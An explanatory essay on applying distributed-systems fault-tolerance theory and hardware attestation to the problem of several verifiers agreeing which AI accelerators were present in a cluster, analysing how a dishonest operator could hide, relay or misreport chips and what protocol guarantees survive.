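# Fault-tolerance theory for agreeing which AI chips were present in an attested cluster

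## What a verifier needs to know about a cluster

An AI cluster is a set of servers connected by a fast network so that they work as one computer. Each server holds several accelerators, which are processors built for AI work, such as NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). Training a leading AI model uses thousands of accelerators, often for months. Chips are physical objects that someone has to buy, power and house, so researchers and governments see them as a way to check what AI developers do. Any such check depends on knowing which accelerators took part in a computation.

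Researchers in distributed systems, the branch of computer science that deals with separate machines working together, have studied a closely related problem since the 1980s. They study how machines agree on which of them belong to a group, and how many can fail or send false information before agreement breaks down. Few published works connect this theory to AI chips. The theory was developed for ordinary networked computers, and the published work on AI chips mostly treats one chip or one server at a time.

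The *operator* runs the cluster, controls its power, network, host computers and building, and may have a reason to lie. The *verifier* is the outside party that wants to know which accelerators were present. A *membership list* names the accelerators present during a given interval.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that a regulator must know which devices a cluster includes to tell whether a developer's report of its training activity is complete. Otherwise, the developer can report selectively, even if it uses signed measurements from each chip. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate checking declared uses of computing from showing that no undeclared uses exist. An operator who leaves a few hundred chips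 off the cluster's membership list can pass every check on declared uses. A membership list helps with undeclared use inside a known data centre, but not with secret data centres, which Baker and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

Our example is a hypothetical cluster of 16,384 accelerators in 2,048 servers of eight. One operator runs it, and four outside parties want the same membership list. These parties don't trust the operator and may not trust one another. The cluster is not especially large, since O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips as an example of what a frontier developer uses.

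### How attestation works

Attestation is a signed statement from protected hardware about its identity and state, with a random challenge used to show that the statement is fresh. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU at the factory and, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, never exposes that key to software, firmware or the host system. Anyone with the matching public key can check the chip's signatures, which are infeasible to forge without the private key.

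A signature from an unknown key proves little, so the maker vouches for the key with a certificate. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's system, describes a chain of five certificates. The first is NVIDIA's root certificate, the second is for the chip model, and the third is for the provisioner, the authority that signs for individual devices. The fourth is for the device's own fused key. That key signs the fifth, which the verifier uses to check the GPU's reports. The GPU supplies two of the five, and the driver on the host supplies the others. A verifier that already holds a genuine copy of the root certificate can detect a forged certificate further down the chain, whether the GPU or the driver supplied it.

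The verifier then sends a random number, a *nonce*, and the chip includes it in the report that it signs. A recording of last week's report carries last week's nonce and fails the check. This protection depends on who chooses the number. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*, which covers the switch trays of its GB200 rack systems, makes the nonce optional in one interface: if the caller leaves it out, the tray's own management controller generates one. A remote verifier that accepts such a report has no assurance of its own that the report is recent. Where a separate service does the checking, the IETF's draft *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026) describes two options. The party that relies on the result can create the nonce and pass it to the service, or the service can copy the nonce from the report into its result for that party to inspect. (The IETF, or Internet Engineering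 Task Force, writes the internet's technical standards.)

Besides the nonce, the signed report contains *measurements*, which are short cryptographic fingerprints of the chip's firmware and settings. Different firmware produces a different fingerprint, so the verifier compares the measurements with *reference values*, the fingerprints of approved versions. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes several online services for this work: one publishes the reference values, another compares a chip's report with them and returns a signed result, and a third shows whether a certificate is still valid. A customer can also run the comparison locally.

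The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the standard reference for these terms, defines a "verifier" as whoever appraises the evidence and a "relying party" as whoever acts on the result. When NVIDIA's service makes the comparison, NVIDIA is the verifier in the IETF's sense, and our four outside parties are relying parties. They depend on NVIDIA for both the certificates and the appraisal. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* states that the company also supplies the reference values for its networking products.

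Alpay and Alpay (2026) point out in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* that many rented accelerators give an ordinary tenant no access to the vendor's attestation. For the example cluster, we assume that all 16,384 chips can attest.

### What the tools report for one server

NVIDIA's tool for a server of eight Hopper GPUs first counts the GPUs and the NVSwitches, the chips that carry traffic between GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, the tool then confirms that each device is in the right security mode, collects the GPUs' reports and has them appraised, and repeats the process for the switches. Finally, it checks that the links between the devices match the expected layout. The sample run in NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* finds eight GPUs and four switches, uses one nonce for the GPUs and another for the switches, and ends with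 a table of five successful stages. NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier* requires a single system with all eight GPUs and four switches assigned to one tenant.

NVIDIA's public *GPU Claims* lists each statement that the appraisal can return about a GPU, including whether the nonce matched, whether the signature and certificates were valid, whether the measurements agreed with the reference values, and whether debugging was off. The result also gives the hardware model and a device identifier. An optional field identifies the GPU's links to switches, and NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* has a matching field for the switch's side of those links. Neither list has a field for the building, the job the chip was running, or any other server.

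Intel offers a service that combines this result with attestation of the server's processor. A confidential virtual machine, which the processor shields from the host's software, gathers the evidence. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same pairing on NVIDIA's newer chips. Intel's service accepts at most eight GPUs per request and returns one overall true-or-false value plus details for each GPU (Intel, 2026). The evidence comes from the GPU driver on the server being attested. If NVIDIA's appraisal service is down or times out, Intel's service in its standard setup returns an error and no result.

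Vendors are now moving from the server to the rack. NVIDIA advertises confidential computing across the whole of its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. In the abstract of a June talk, two of its engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), described attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches "as a unified trusted system" as a challenge. The example cluster would fill about 228 such racks, so even if rack attestation works perfectly, someone would still have to combine about 228 results.

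### Faults, timing and agreement

Distributed-systems theory studies how to combine results from many machines. Its central problem is *consensus*, in which several participants each start with a value, exchange messages, and must all settle on one value even though some of them may be faulty. The participants might be accelerators, servers or the four verifiers. The designer chooses which, and also chooses *f*, the largest number of faulty participants, out of *n* in total, that the design must tolerate.

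Theorists divide the requirements on such a protocol into safety and liveness properties. A *safety* property states that something bad never happens, for instance that two verifiers never finish with different lists. A *liveness* property states that something good eventually happens, for instance that every verifier does finish. A breach of safety happens at a definite moment, and nothing later can repair it. A breach of liveness is harder to establish, because at any given moment a late list might still be on its way. The two requirements can conflict, since a verifier can avoid publishing anything false by never publishing at all, but this violates liveness.

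How a participant can go wrong is the *fault model*. Three classes cover most of the literature, each wider than the one before:

- *Crash fault*: a participant stops and sends nothing more. A server's power supply burns out and its eight accelerators fall silent.
- *Omission fault*: a participant follows its program, but some messages to or from it get lost or blocked. An accelerator signs its report correctly and an overloaded network switch drops the reply. ("General omission" covers losses in both directions, and crashes too.)
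- *Byzantine fault*: a participant may do anything, including lie and collude. A server's management software shows eight accelerators to one verifier and seven to another.

*Equivocation* means sending different messages to different participants in the same step, as that management software does. A hostile operator doesn't fit neatly into one class, because it can silence honest chips as well as run dishonest software.

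Timing assumptions matter as much as faults do. In a *synchronous* network, every message arrives within a known time limit, so a participant that misses the limit must be faulty. A dedicated line between the verifier's own equipment and a server might come close to this. An *asynchronous* network has no time limit. A reply that passes through the operator's hosts and switches may take a millisecond or a week, and a verifier that is still waiting cannot tell a dead accelerator from a slow path. In a *partially synchronous* network, delays can be unbounded for a while but eventually become bounded. For example, a network failure might hold up replies from two hundred servers until engineers fix it, at a time nobody can predict.

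These definitions all come from work on other machines. Applying them to accelerators requires a small inference, because an accelerator that answers challenges over a network is a participant like any other. It is harder to say what the participants should agree on.

### Four requirements on the list

Let $P$ be the set of accelerators present in the cluster during the interval, $U$ the set that the computation used, and $L_i$ the list that verifier $i$ ends up with. The requirements below adapt the usual consensus conditions to this purpose, but no attestation standard cited here imposes them.

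1. *Soundness*: every accelerator on the list was there, so $L_i \subseteq P$.
2. *Completeness*: every accelerator that the computation used is on the list, so $U \subseteq L_i$.
3. *Agreement*: any two verifiers that follow the protocol hold the same list, so $L_i = L_j$.
4. *Termination*: every verifier that follows the protocol has its final list after a finite time.

Each requirement is trivial to meet alone. An empty list is sound. If NVIDIA made all the chips in the cluster, a list of every accelerator it has ever sold is complete. Four verifiers that always write down the same fixed list agree and finish immediately.

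Soundness and completeness together mean that $U \subseteq L_i \subseteq P$. A spare server that sits idle in the rack belongs to $P$ but not to $U$, so a list may include it or leave it out. Two lists can therefore both be sound and complete and still differ, so agreement must be a separate requirement. If two governments hold different lists, they can end up arguing about the lists instead of the operator's conduct.

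The first three requirements are safety properties, and termination is a liveness property. Termination requires only that the protocol finish in a finite time, so an auditor will probably want a deadline as well.

Under suitable assumptions, ordinary consensus provides agreement and termination, but it does much less for soundness and completeness, which have to come from the evidence. Its usual *validity* condition requires that if all participants start with the same value, they settle on that value. The condition doesn't refer to which chips are actually in the building, so four verifiers that all start with the same false list will agree on it even when the protocol works as designed.

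### Why thousands of valid attestations are not enough

Each of the four verifiers could request results from every GPU. At eight GPUs per request, that takes 2,048 requests per verifier, or 8,192 in all. Even if every chip's key is safe and every result is valid, the verifiers can still fail on all four counts.

Completeness fails first and most easily. Suppose the operator attests 2,000 servers and never mentions the other 48. The verifiers receive 16,000 valid results, none of which shows that 384 accelerators are missing. Inside a single server, the switches offer some protection, because a switch that reports links to eight GPUs would reveal the omission if only seven had attested. No comparable field links one server to the next. The ordinary equipment doesn't have the information either. O'Gara and colleagues note that a host processor can detect its own local interfaces but may have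 no information about the cluster's overall layout, and that network cards and switches have information only about the devices directly connected to them.

Soundness fails if the operator receives a challenge meant for server 300, forwards it to a genuine server in another city and returns the reply. The nonce matches and the signature is valid, but the accelerators aren't in the cluster. This is a relay attack, and Nertney and Gilson list binding separate components into one trusted system, to prevent relay and substitution, among the difficulties they have met. Soundness can also fail after attestation. NVIDIA describes the attestation handshake as typically a one-time event at startup, so a server that attested in the morning may have left the cluster by the afternoon. The operator could also use the same eight chips to answer many requests. The verifier can easily catch this if it compares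 device identifiers across requests and doesn't just read the true-or-false value at the top of each response.

Suppose the operator shows servers 1 to 2,000 to one verifier and servers 49 to 2,048 to another. Each verifier holds 16,000 valid results, but their lists share only 1,952 servers. Neither can discover this from its own results, because no GPU's report contains information about what other verifiers have received. Lists can also differ when nobody lies. If NVIDIA's appraisal service times out during one verifier's request but not another's, the first verifier's list will be eight accelerators shorter.

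A server may also fail to answer. Intel recommends that client software retry when the appraisal service is slow, and warns that the nonce may expire during a long delay. That is sensible advice for a customer who wants to start a job, but it doesn't specify when to stop retrying. The server may have lost power, the network may have dropped its reply, or the operator may be blocking it, and the verifier can't tell which from outside. The verifier has to choose between closing its list, which may leave out accelerators that the computation used, and waiting, possibly forever.

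One natural fix is to put a single device in charge. The IETF's architecture allows for this with its *composite device*, such as a large router made of many modules. A "lead attester" collects the other modules' evidence and adds its own evidence about the layout of the whole. A router's main module can plausibly detect what is in every slot. A cluster of 2,048 servers needs a lead attester that can detect every server and that the operator cannot deceive, and none of the published tools described above supplies one. O'Gara and colleagues leave as an open research question how to combine attestations of individual devices into a single architecture that verifies the number of interconnected chips.

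## Choosing a fault model for chips their operator controls

A verifier can't say how many faulty machines its design will survive until it has decided what a faulty machine may do. Designers of ordinary distributed systems usually settle this by assumption. As Malkhi, Nayak and Ren explain in *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2019), they pick the assumptions first and then a protocol to match, and the protocol loses its guarantees if the real system turns out differently. For an AI cluster, much of the choice comes down to facts that an auditor can establish. Six kinds of control matter:

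- *Power*: whoever can switch off a server can stop its eight accelerators.
- *Network*: whoever runs the switches can drop, delay or repeat messages, but can't alter a signed report without spoiling the signature.
- *Host software*: whoever installs the driver and management software can leave accelerators out, show verifiers different lists or relay challenges.
- *Firmware*: this code runs on the accelerator itself. Someone who can install altered firmware that still passes the comparison with the reference values can make the chip sign false statements.
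- *Signing keys*: a copy of one chip's key lets its holder sign in that chip's name from anywhere. A copy of a key that certifies other keys is much worse, because its holder can invent chips that nobody ever built.
- *Physical access*: someone who can open a server can move its chips, and with enough skill and time may gain control of the firmware or the keys as well.

The operator of the example cluster has all of these except control of the firmware and signing keys, which come from NVIDIA. The open question is what the operator can do to a chip on its workbench.

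The table matches patterns of control over AI chips to fault models. The fault models come from research on ordinary networked computers, and the matching is an inference, not a published result.

| What the operator controls | Fault model | What can go wrong | Effect on the membership list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hostile: the verifier trusts whoever runs the cluster, and failed servers stay off | Crash | An accelerator stops for good | The list may lack a chip that worked and then died |
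| Nothing hostile, but failed servers restart | Crash with recovery | An accelerator stops, then returns without whatever it held in memory | The list may lack a chip that was restarting when the challenge came |
| Power and network only | General omission | An accelerator stops, or some messages to or from it disappear | The operator can hide chips but can't invent any |
| Power, network and host software, while firmware, keys and chip hardware stay intact | Hybrid: the host is Byzantine and the chip can only fall silent | The host does anything; the chip answers truthfully or not at all | The operator can hide chips, show verifiers different lists, and relay challenges to real chips elsewhere |
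| Firmware or signing keys too, by any route | Byzantine, for host and chip alike | Both do anything | The operator can also list chips that don't exist |
| Nothing hostile, but a defect corrupts results without raising an error | Byzantine, for the defective part only | One part produces wrong output | A good chip fails its check, or a wrong list looks right |

### Breakdowns and silent errors

Hardware fails often enough that every design has to allow for it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100 chips, nearly the size of the example cluster. The run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or one every 2.8 hours on average, and Meta traced 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. A verifier that takes a day to assemble its list should therefore expect some failures during that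 day, even if the operator is honest.

Crash models suit this kind of failure and are easy to design for. In a crash model, an accelerator that stops answering has also stopped computing, so leaving it off the list from then on does no harm. But a hostile operator can block an accelerator's replies to the verifier while using it to train a model.

The usual way of setting the limit $f$ also stops working. Proofs for crash faults usually hold even if the failures come at the worst possible moments, but only if there are at most $f$ of them. Engineers normally set $f$ from failure rates, which don't predict how many servers an operator will disconnect on purpose.

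The crash-recovery model is closer than the plain crash model to how servers behave, since many come back after a restart. A restarted server has the same fused keys in its accelerators but may have lost the verifier's nonce, so the verifier has to send a new challenge. Crash-recovery is a modest extension of the crash model, and it also assumes that the operator isn't trying to deceive the verifier.

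*Silent data corruption* is harder to classify. A defective chip computes a wrong result, raises no error and keeps running. The fault isn't malicious, but a crash model doesn't cover it because the chip hasn't stopped. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) classes malfunctioning and misconfigured machines as Byzantine, together with malicious ones, and lists altering data as one of their possible behaviors. This is the right classification for a protocol, because a recipient of wrong data can't tell whether the cause was a defect or deliberate deception.

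The damage an error does to a membership list depends on where it happens. If a defect garbles a report after the chip has signed it, the signature check fails and the verifier counts the chip as missing. If it garbles a measurement before the chip signs, the signature is valid but the measurement almost certainly won't match a reference value, so the verifier again excludes a good chip. An error is more dangerous on the host that tallies the results, because the host can lose one identifier and then validly sign the incomplete list. Two hosts that tally separately would probably expose the error, since independent defects are unlikely to drop the same chip. But separate tallies don't help if one operator has installed the same dishonest software on both hosts.

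### When the operator chooses what fails

The general omission model suits an operator that controls the wires and power switches but not the computers. A landlord could be in this position if the hosts in its building ran software that the verifiers had installed and could check. The landlord could cut off any accelerator, but the answers that still reached the four verifiers would be consistent. Few AI clusters fit this model, because operators install their own host software.

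When the operator controls the hosts, the hybrid model is the natural candidate. *Mixed Fault Tolerance Protocols with Trusted Execution Environment* (2022) describes the same split between host and protected hardware for ordinary servers. If the protection of a trusted execution environment (a protected part of a processor) is intact, an adversary may try to disconnect it from the network but can't corrupt what it executes. Several proofs for other machines show that a protocol can tolerate more faults when hardware prevents faulty participants from sending false messages, so that they can only stay silent.

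An accelerator's signed report fits this description well, but it covers only the accelerator. The host adds the count of servers, the claim about which building they are in, and the list itself, all of which are subject to Byzantine faults. These faults are not independent, because the hosts share an owner. Malkhi and colleagues give the standard limits for Byzantine faults as one third of participants in a partially synchronous network and one half in a synchronous one. An operator that installs the same faulty software on all 2,048 hosts exceeds both limits at once. A Byzantine model is therefore correct for the hosts, but no voting scheme among them can produce a list that the verifiers should trust.

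### What chip vendors promise against an attacker who holds the hardware

The hybrid model needs chips that stay intact inside the operator's building, but two of the companies whose processors support these systems decline to promise that. In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel responded to research on physical attacks against its recent server processors by maintaining its position that such attacks are out of scope. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), AMD said it plans no mitigation for a reported physical attack on its confidential virtual machine technology, because the attack falls outside the published threat model. These positions matter for accelerators because a confidential virtual machine on the server's processor gathers the GPUs' evidence.

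NVIDIA's *Hopper Confidential Computing GA Release Notes* lists a missing key-rotation feature as a known issue and warns that a sophisticated attacker with physical or administrator access might capture encrypted data and try to break it. This warning is narrower because it covers the secrecy of data in the system, not whether the chip is genuine. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from server hardware, and SecurityWeek quotes them as saying that their attack also breaks GPU attestation.

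When a vendor calls an attack out of scope, it gives no guarantee against the attack and may never fix it, though the attack may still be slow and expensive. Most customers can accept that. A verifier is in a worse position, because Intel and AMD exclude attackers who have physical access to the machine, and the operator has physical access to 2,048 machines for years.

A verifier that wants to use the hybrid model therefore has to secure some of its assumptions by other means. Petrie and Aarne propose an enclosure around the accelerator. They argue that for verification it's enough for the enclosure to show evidence of tampering, even if it can't withstand every attack, because nobody could then tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) separates commercial, non-state and state adversaries and reaches a similar standard, which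 it compares to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

This suggests replacing the single number $f$ with two limits. One is the number of accelerators the operator may silence, which could be all of them. The other is the number it may have tampered with so that they report falsely, which inspections should keep small. How small depends on the operator. Petrie and Aarne expect a company to confine a scheme to a few trusted employees for fear of whistleblowers, though they note that dozens of Volkswagen employees helped make the technical changes used to cheat emissions tests. They estimate that a state could assign hundreds of specialists.

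Tampering mainly threatens soundness. The operator can hide a chip simply by keeping its reports from the verifier, so even a perfect enclosure does not improve completeness.

### Operators who want the run to succeed

A full Byzantine model allows for participants that wreck the system even when this harms them. An AI developer rarely wants to do that, because it has paid for 16,384 accelerators and several months of electricity and gains nothing if the training run collapses. A developer that cheats wants a successful run with a false record.

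Petrie and Aarne treat AI developers under domestic regulation as covert adversaries, who will get around the rules if they can do so undetected. They treat states the same way when a treaty only needs verification, because a state that openly breaks the treaty leaves nothing to verify. But if the hardware is supposed to enforce a state's commitments, the state may attack that hardware openly and on a large scale, perhaps with thousands of experts. A designer who expects this should keep the full Byzantine model and ignore motives.

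Malkhi and colleagues model an *alive-but-corrupt* participant, which will do anything to break safety but helps the protocol finish if it can't. They draw the idea from payment systems, where an attacker can profit by spending the same money twice but earns nothing by stopping the system and may lose fees by doing so.

The model lets a protocol tolerate more corrupt machines. Suppose 100 machines vote on the membership list. The protocol certifies a list once it has 70 votes, and a cautious verifier accepts the list only after 80. Any group of 80 and any group of 70 share at least 80 + 70 − 100 = 50 machines. An honest machine never votes for two conflicting lists in the same round, so the verifier can accept one list while the protocol certifies a conflicting one only if at least 50 machines are corrupt. The design is therefore safe against 49 corrupt machines. The protocol can still finish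 if 20 machines refuse to vote, because 80 remain. It tolerates 20 Byzantine machines and 29 alive-but-corrupt ones, 49 in all, whereas the usual partially synchronous design tolerates 33 faulty machines of any kind.

In general, let $q_r$ be the fraction of votes that certifies a list and $q_c$ the fraction that a verifier waits for, with $q_c \ge q_r$. If $B$ is the fraction of Byzantine machines and $P$ the fraction of alive-but-corrupt ones, the conditions are

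$$B + P < q_c + q_r - 1 \quad \text{(safety)}, \qquad B \le 1 - q_c \quad \text{(liveness)}.$$

The extra tolerance has a price. With the numbers above, the design can stand only 20 machines that refuse to vote, instead of 33.

Each verifier can also choose its own $q_c$. A verifier more worried about lies than delays could wait for 90 votes. It would then be safe against 59 corrupt machines, of which at most 10 may refuse to vote. Verifiers whose assumptions are correct all end up with the same list, even if their assumptions differ, which suits four parties that disagree about how dishonest the operator is. But a verifier with a wrong assumption may accept a list and later have to withdraw it, which is awkward for a government that has already acted on it.

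The model is still in use. *Orcaella* (2026), a protocol for replicated services, lets a client tolerate extra alive-but-corrupt machines by waiting two more message delays. If those machines attack, the protocol stops making progress until a recovery procedure finishes.

The model is a poor fit for the accelerators themselves. It assumes that an attacker gains nothing from silence, but here the operator benefits from it, because servers that never answer stay off the membership list while they go on working. Safety in this protocol also means only that the verifiers agree, so four verifiers who share the same incomplete list still satisfy it.

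The model is a better fit for machines that vote on the list. If those machines stall, the operator has no list, which attracts attention, so it has a reason to let the vote finish. But Malkhi and colleagues assume that the adversary chooses which machines to corrupt before the protocol starts, while an operator can reinstall its hosts at any time. Their proof that the protocol keeps making progress also requires every client's assumptions to be correct, and they leave the analysis of incentives as an open problem.

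### Making cheating a bad bet

Most operators are probably better described as afraid of exposure. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell consider businesses, governments and others who would cheat if they didn't fear the embarrassment of getting caught. They wrote about secure multiparty computation, in which parties that distrust each other compute a joint result without revealing their inputs, but the basic idea doesn't depend on that setting.

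A protocol in their model has a *deterrence factor* $\varepsilon$, a number between 0 and 1. Put loosely, it guarantees that

$$\Pr[\text{the others catch the cheat}] \ge \varepsilon \cdot \Pr[\text{the cheat succeeds}].$$

The right-hand side includes the probability of cheating because no protocol could promise to catch every adversary half the time. An adversary that plays honestly 99 times in 100 can be caught at most one time in 100. The definition also forbids false accusations, apart from a negligible chance. It covers every possible adversary, including one that doesn't mind exposure, which faces the same risk of detection but may cheat anyway.

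Aumann and Lindell reach $\varepsilon = 1/2$ by having one party prepare two copies of an encrypted circuit and the other open one at random to check it. With ten copies they reach 9/10. Random inspection of servers works on the same principle. Suppose inspectors open 100 of the 2,048 server positions and compare what they find with the list. If the operator has left 48 servers off the list but kept them in their racks, the inspectors have about a 91% chance of finding at least one. If it has left off only one server, the chance is about 5%. The verifier therefore has to decide how many hidden accelerators would matter before it can assign a value to $\varepsilon$.

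The size of the penalty matters too. Aumann and Lindell offer three versions of their definition, and in the strongest one a cheater gains nothing if caught. But by the time inspectors find an operator's hidden servers, the operator may have been training a model on them for months, and it keeps the model. If the operator gains $G$ by cheating and loses $L$ if exposed, then on a simple expected-value calculation cheating is worthwhile whenever $G > \varepsilon L$. At a 91% chance of detection, a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough to deter. At 5%, it has to be about twenty times the gain. A fine might be large enough to deter a company, but it's much less clear what penalty would deter a state that expects a military advantage.

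A designer can use the covert model alongside those in the table, because it describes the owner rather than the machines. The hybrid model covers what each accelerator can do, and the covert model helps the designer set the number of inspections.

Crashes complicate this arrangement. Under Aumann and Lindell's basic definition, a party that stops halfway may count as a cheat. They defend this by arguing that an honest party can save its messages to disk and resume after a restart, so a crash that destroys the disk at the critical moment would look very suspicious. That may be true with a few computers, but a dead server is routine in a cluster that has hardware trouble several times a day, and Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator could report a small number of tampered devices as "lost".

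Aumann and Lindell also give a stricter definition, under which an honest party that merely stops never counts as a cheat. For accelerators, that would let chips stop responding without consequence, which is the easiest way to hide them. A workable rule would probably allow some unexplained absences and impose consequences for exceeding the limit. Such consequences have a precedent in nuclear non-proliferation practice, which Baker and colleagues note can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. They add that an AI agreement could define the refusal as a procedural violation in its own right.

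Because the four verifiers may not trust one another, they also need a covert model in which a verifier that catches the operator cheating can prove it to the others. Without proof, the operator can deny cheating, and the other three verifiers cannot tell a real discovery from a false accusation. According to *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015), a party that catches a cheat in the original covert model cannot prove it to anyone else. Asharov and Orlandi later extended the model so that the honest party can produce a proof of cheating that any third party can check.

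Aiyer and colleagues go further in modelling self-interest with their *Byzantine-altruistic-rational* (BAR) model. Besides Byzantine participants, it includes altruistic ones, which follow the protocol even against their own interest, and rational ones, which depart from it only when they gain by doing so. Their protocols work even if every non-Byzantine participant is rational, as long as at most $(n-2)/3$ of the $n$ participants are Byzantine. They used the model to design a shared backup service for groups such as 30 co-workers, 500 students in a dormitory and 50 non-profit organisations.

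In all of those groups, each machine has its own owner. BAR assumes that rational participants don't collude and counts any that do as Byzantine. With 2,048 servers, it can tolerate at most 682 Byzantine ones, but a single operator's servers can all collude, so the guarantee no longer holds. (Alive-but-corrupt participants, by contrast, may collude freely.) Applying BAR also requires knowing what rational participants want, and a verifier can only guess how much an unrecorded accelerator is worth to its operator. The model might suit the verifiers better, since they have separate owners and interests.

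BAR's treatment of evidence carries over to the cluster. If a host signs one list for one verifier and a conflicting list for another, the two signatures together prove its misconduct to anyone who checks them. Silence leaves no such proof, because one side claims that the other failed to answer, the other denies it, and an outsider can't judge between them. Aiyer and colleagues get around this by sending requests through a replicated service that many machines run jointly. If a participant doesn't reply, a quorum of those machines issues a proof of its failure. If the four verifiers ran such a service, they could at least agree that server 300 didn't answer, though not on why.

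## What tamper-resistant hardware changes, and what it cannot

In the hybrid model, an accelerator can stop responding but can't send false messages. Researchers have proved how much an agreement protocol improves when every participant has a protected part of this kind. Their proofs concern ordinary computers, smart cards and network cards, so any application of them to the example cluster is an inference.

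### Making lying machines look crashed

A group that can't tell which of its members are lying has to outvote them, which takes many honest members. If the members could test one another, they could ignore the liars. Herzog, Millen and colleagues at MITRE (2009) built such a test out of attestation in *Using Attestation to Lift Crash Resilience to Byzantine Resilience*. A shorter paper, *Attestation Turns Crash Tolerance into Byzantine Tolerance*, sketches the result.

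In their design, each honest computer, or *node*, runs a *dispatcher*, a program that handles all its network messages. When node A first tries to message node B, B's dispatcher sends A a nonce and asks for a report on the software A is running, signed by a small security chip in A. If the report is good, the two dispatchers share a secret key, and B accepts any message from A that carries an authentication code made with that key. If the report is bad or never arrives, B's dispatcher withholds the key and drops everything A sends.

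Without a good report, the program on B receives nothing from A, just as if the connection had crashed. An algorithm that handles crashed connections will therefore also handle machines that send false messages, with no change to its logic.

To prove this, Herzog and colleagues compare two model networks. The *ideal* network has only innocent faults: nodes crash and restart, connections go down and come back, and messages get lost. The *real* network has all of these faults and Byzantine nodes as well, but each honest node has a dispatcher. A *trace* is a sequence of events at the honest nodes, such as sending a message, receiving one, crashing or restarting. The theorem states that, for any algorithm,

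$$\text{traces}(\text{real network}) = \text{traces}(\text{ideal network}),$$

provided that in the ideal network every connection from a Byzantine node to an honest one is down and stays down. Any property of traces that holds in the ideal network therefore holds in the real one. "No two honest nodes output different lists" is one such property. The algorithm still has to handle lost messages and dead connections itself, because the dispatcher does nothing about those.

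The proof assumes perfect attestation, meaning that an honest node's dispatcher never misjudges another node. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that no technology of the time could guarantee this. They also assume that a node that starts out honest never becomes Byzantine, so the proof does not cover a server that attests and later loads different software.

Here, a node counts as "honest" only if it runs exactly the same program as the others. A server running a slightly older version counts as Byzantine and would be dropped from the membership list, even though nobody had tampered with it. It is worse to count a node as honest when its report can't be trusted. This happens if the approved program reads the number of servers from a file that the operator wrote, because the program will pass attestation and then report the operator's number.

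The theorem protects honest nodes from dishonest ones, so it needs some honest nodes. If the operator installs its own software on all 2,048 hosts, a verifier's dispatcher will reject them all and the list will be empty. The design becomes useful when the hosts run software the verifiers have approved, perhaps inside confidential virtual machines. Even then, it prevents only false reports, and an operator can still hide accelerators by withholding reports.

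### Tamper-proof modules on dishonest hosts

The example cluster more closely resembles the system in *TrustedPals* (Fort, Freiling and colleagues, 2006). Each participant has a tamper-proof module, in practice a smart card, attached to an untrusted host computer. The module relies on the host for power and network access, so the host can switch it off or drop its messages, but can't read or alter them. A Byzantine host can therefore cause only general omission faults in the module.

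An accelerator in an operator's server is in much the same position as the smart card, except that the card runs the agreement program itself, while NVIDIA's published tools only have a GPU sign reports about its own state. Another protected component, such as a confidential virtual machine on the host, would have to run the program for the GPU.

Fort and colleagues wanted to carry out secure multiparty computation. They proved that the hosts can do this exactly when the modules can solve a problem called *uniform interactive consistency*. Each participant $i$ starts with a value $v_i$, and the participants must agree on a vector $D$ with one entry for each of them:

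- *Termination*: every correct participant eventually decides on a vector.
- *Validity*: $D[i]$ is either $v_i$ or a blank, and it is $v_i$ if participant $i$ isn't faulty.
- *Uniform agreement*: no two participants ever decide on different vectors, even if they are faulty.

Uniformity matters for AI chips because a module whose host blocks some of its messages is faulty by definition, but it may still sign a list that the host can show to a verifier.

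The vector could serve as a membership list if $v_i$ is accelerator $i$'s signed statement that it is present and a blank means that no statement arrived. Validity then rules out invented entries, but it guarantees an entry only for accelerators that aren't faulty. An accelerator counts as faulty as soon as its host blocks its messages, so an operator can block the messages of 384 accelerators without violating any of the three conditions.

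Fort and colleagues build on work by Parvédy and Raynal to show that, even in a synchronous network, the modules can solve the problem only if fewer than half of the hosts are faulty. They call this rather surprising, because secure multiparty computation requires the same majority even without the modules.

Their modules do reduce the communication needed for the computation, since the number of messages no longer depends on what the participants want to compute. In the worst case, that number still grows with the cube of the number of participants. For 16,384 participants, the cube is about 4.4 trillion, so a practical design would need far fewer participants than chips. Fort and colleagues tested a related protocol with four parties, one on a real smart card and three simulated on a PC. The protocol took between four and ten seconds, and more than 10,000 runs with randomly injected faults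 produced no security breach.

### Two truthful lists from one cluster

A short argument shows why half is the limit. Suppose that some protocol still worked when half of the 16,384 chips were faulty. Divide the chips into two groups of 8,192, called A and B, and consider three cases:

1. The operator switches off group B. The protocol tolerates 8,192 faults, so the chips in A must eventually decide. They have no statements from B, so they sign a list that contains only A.
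2. The operator switches off group A instead. The chips in B sign a list that contains only B.
3. The operator leaves every chip running but blocks all agreement messages between the groups. The chips in A receive exactly what they received in case 1, so they sign the list of A. The chips in B sign the list of B.

In case 3 the blocked messages count as omission faults by one of the groups, so there are still only 8,192 faulty chips, but the protocol has produced two different lists, which contradicts uniform agreement. Every signature is valid, and every chip correctly reported which others it could reach. The operator can give one list to one verifier and the other list to another while all 16,384 chips keep training the same model.

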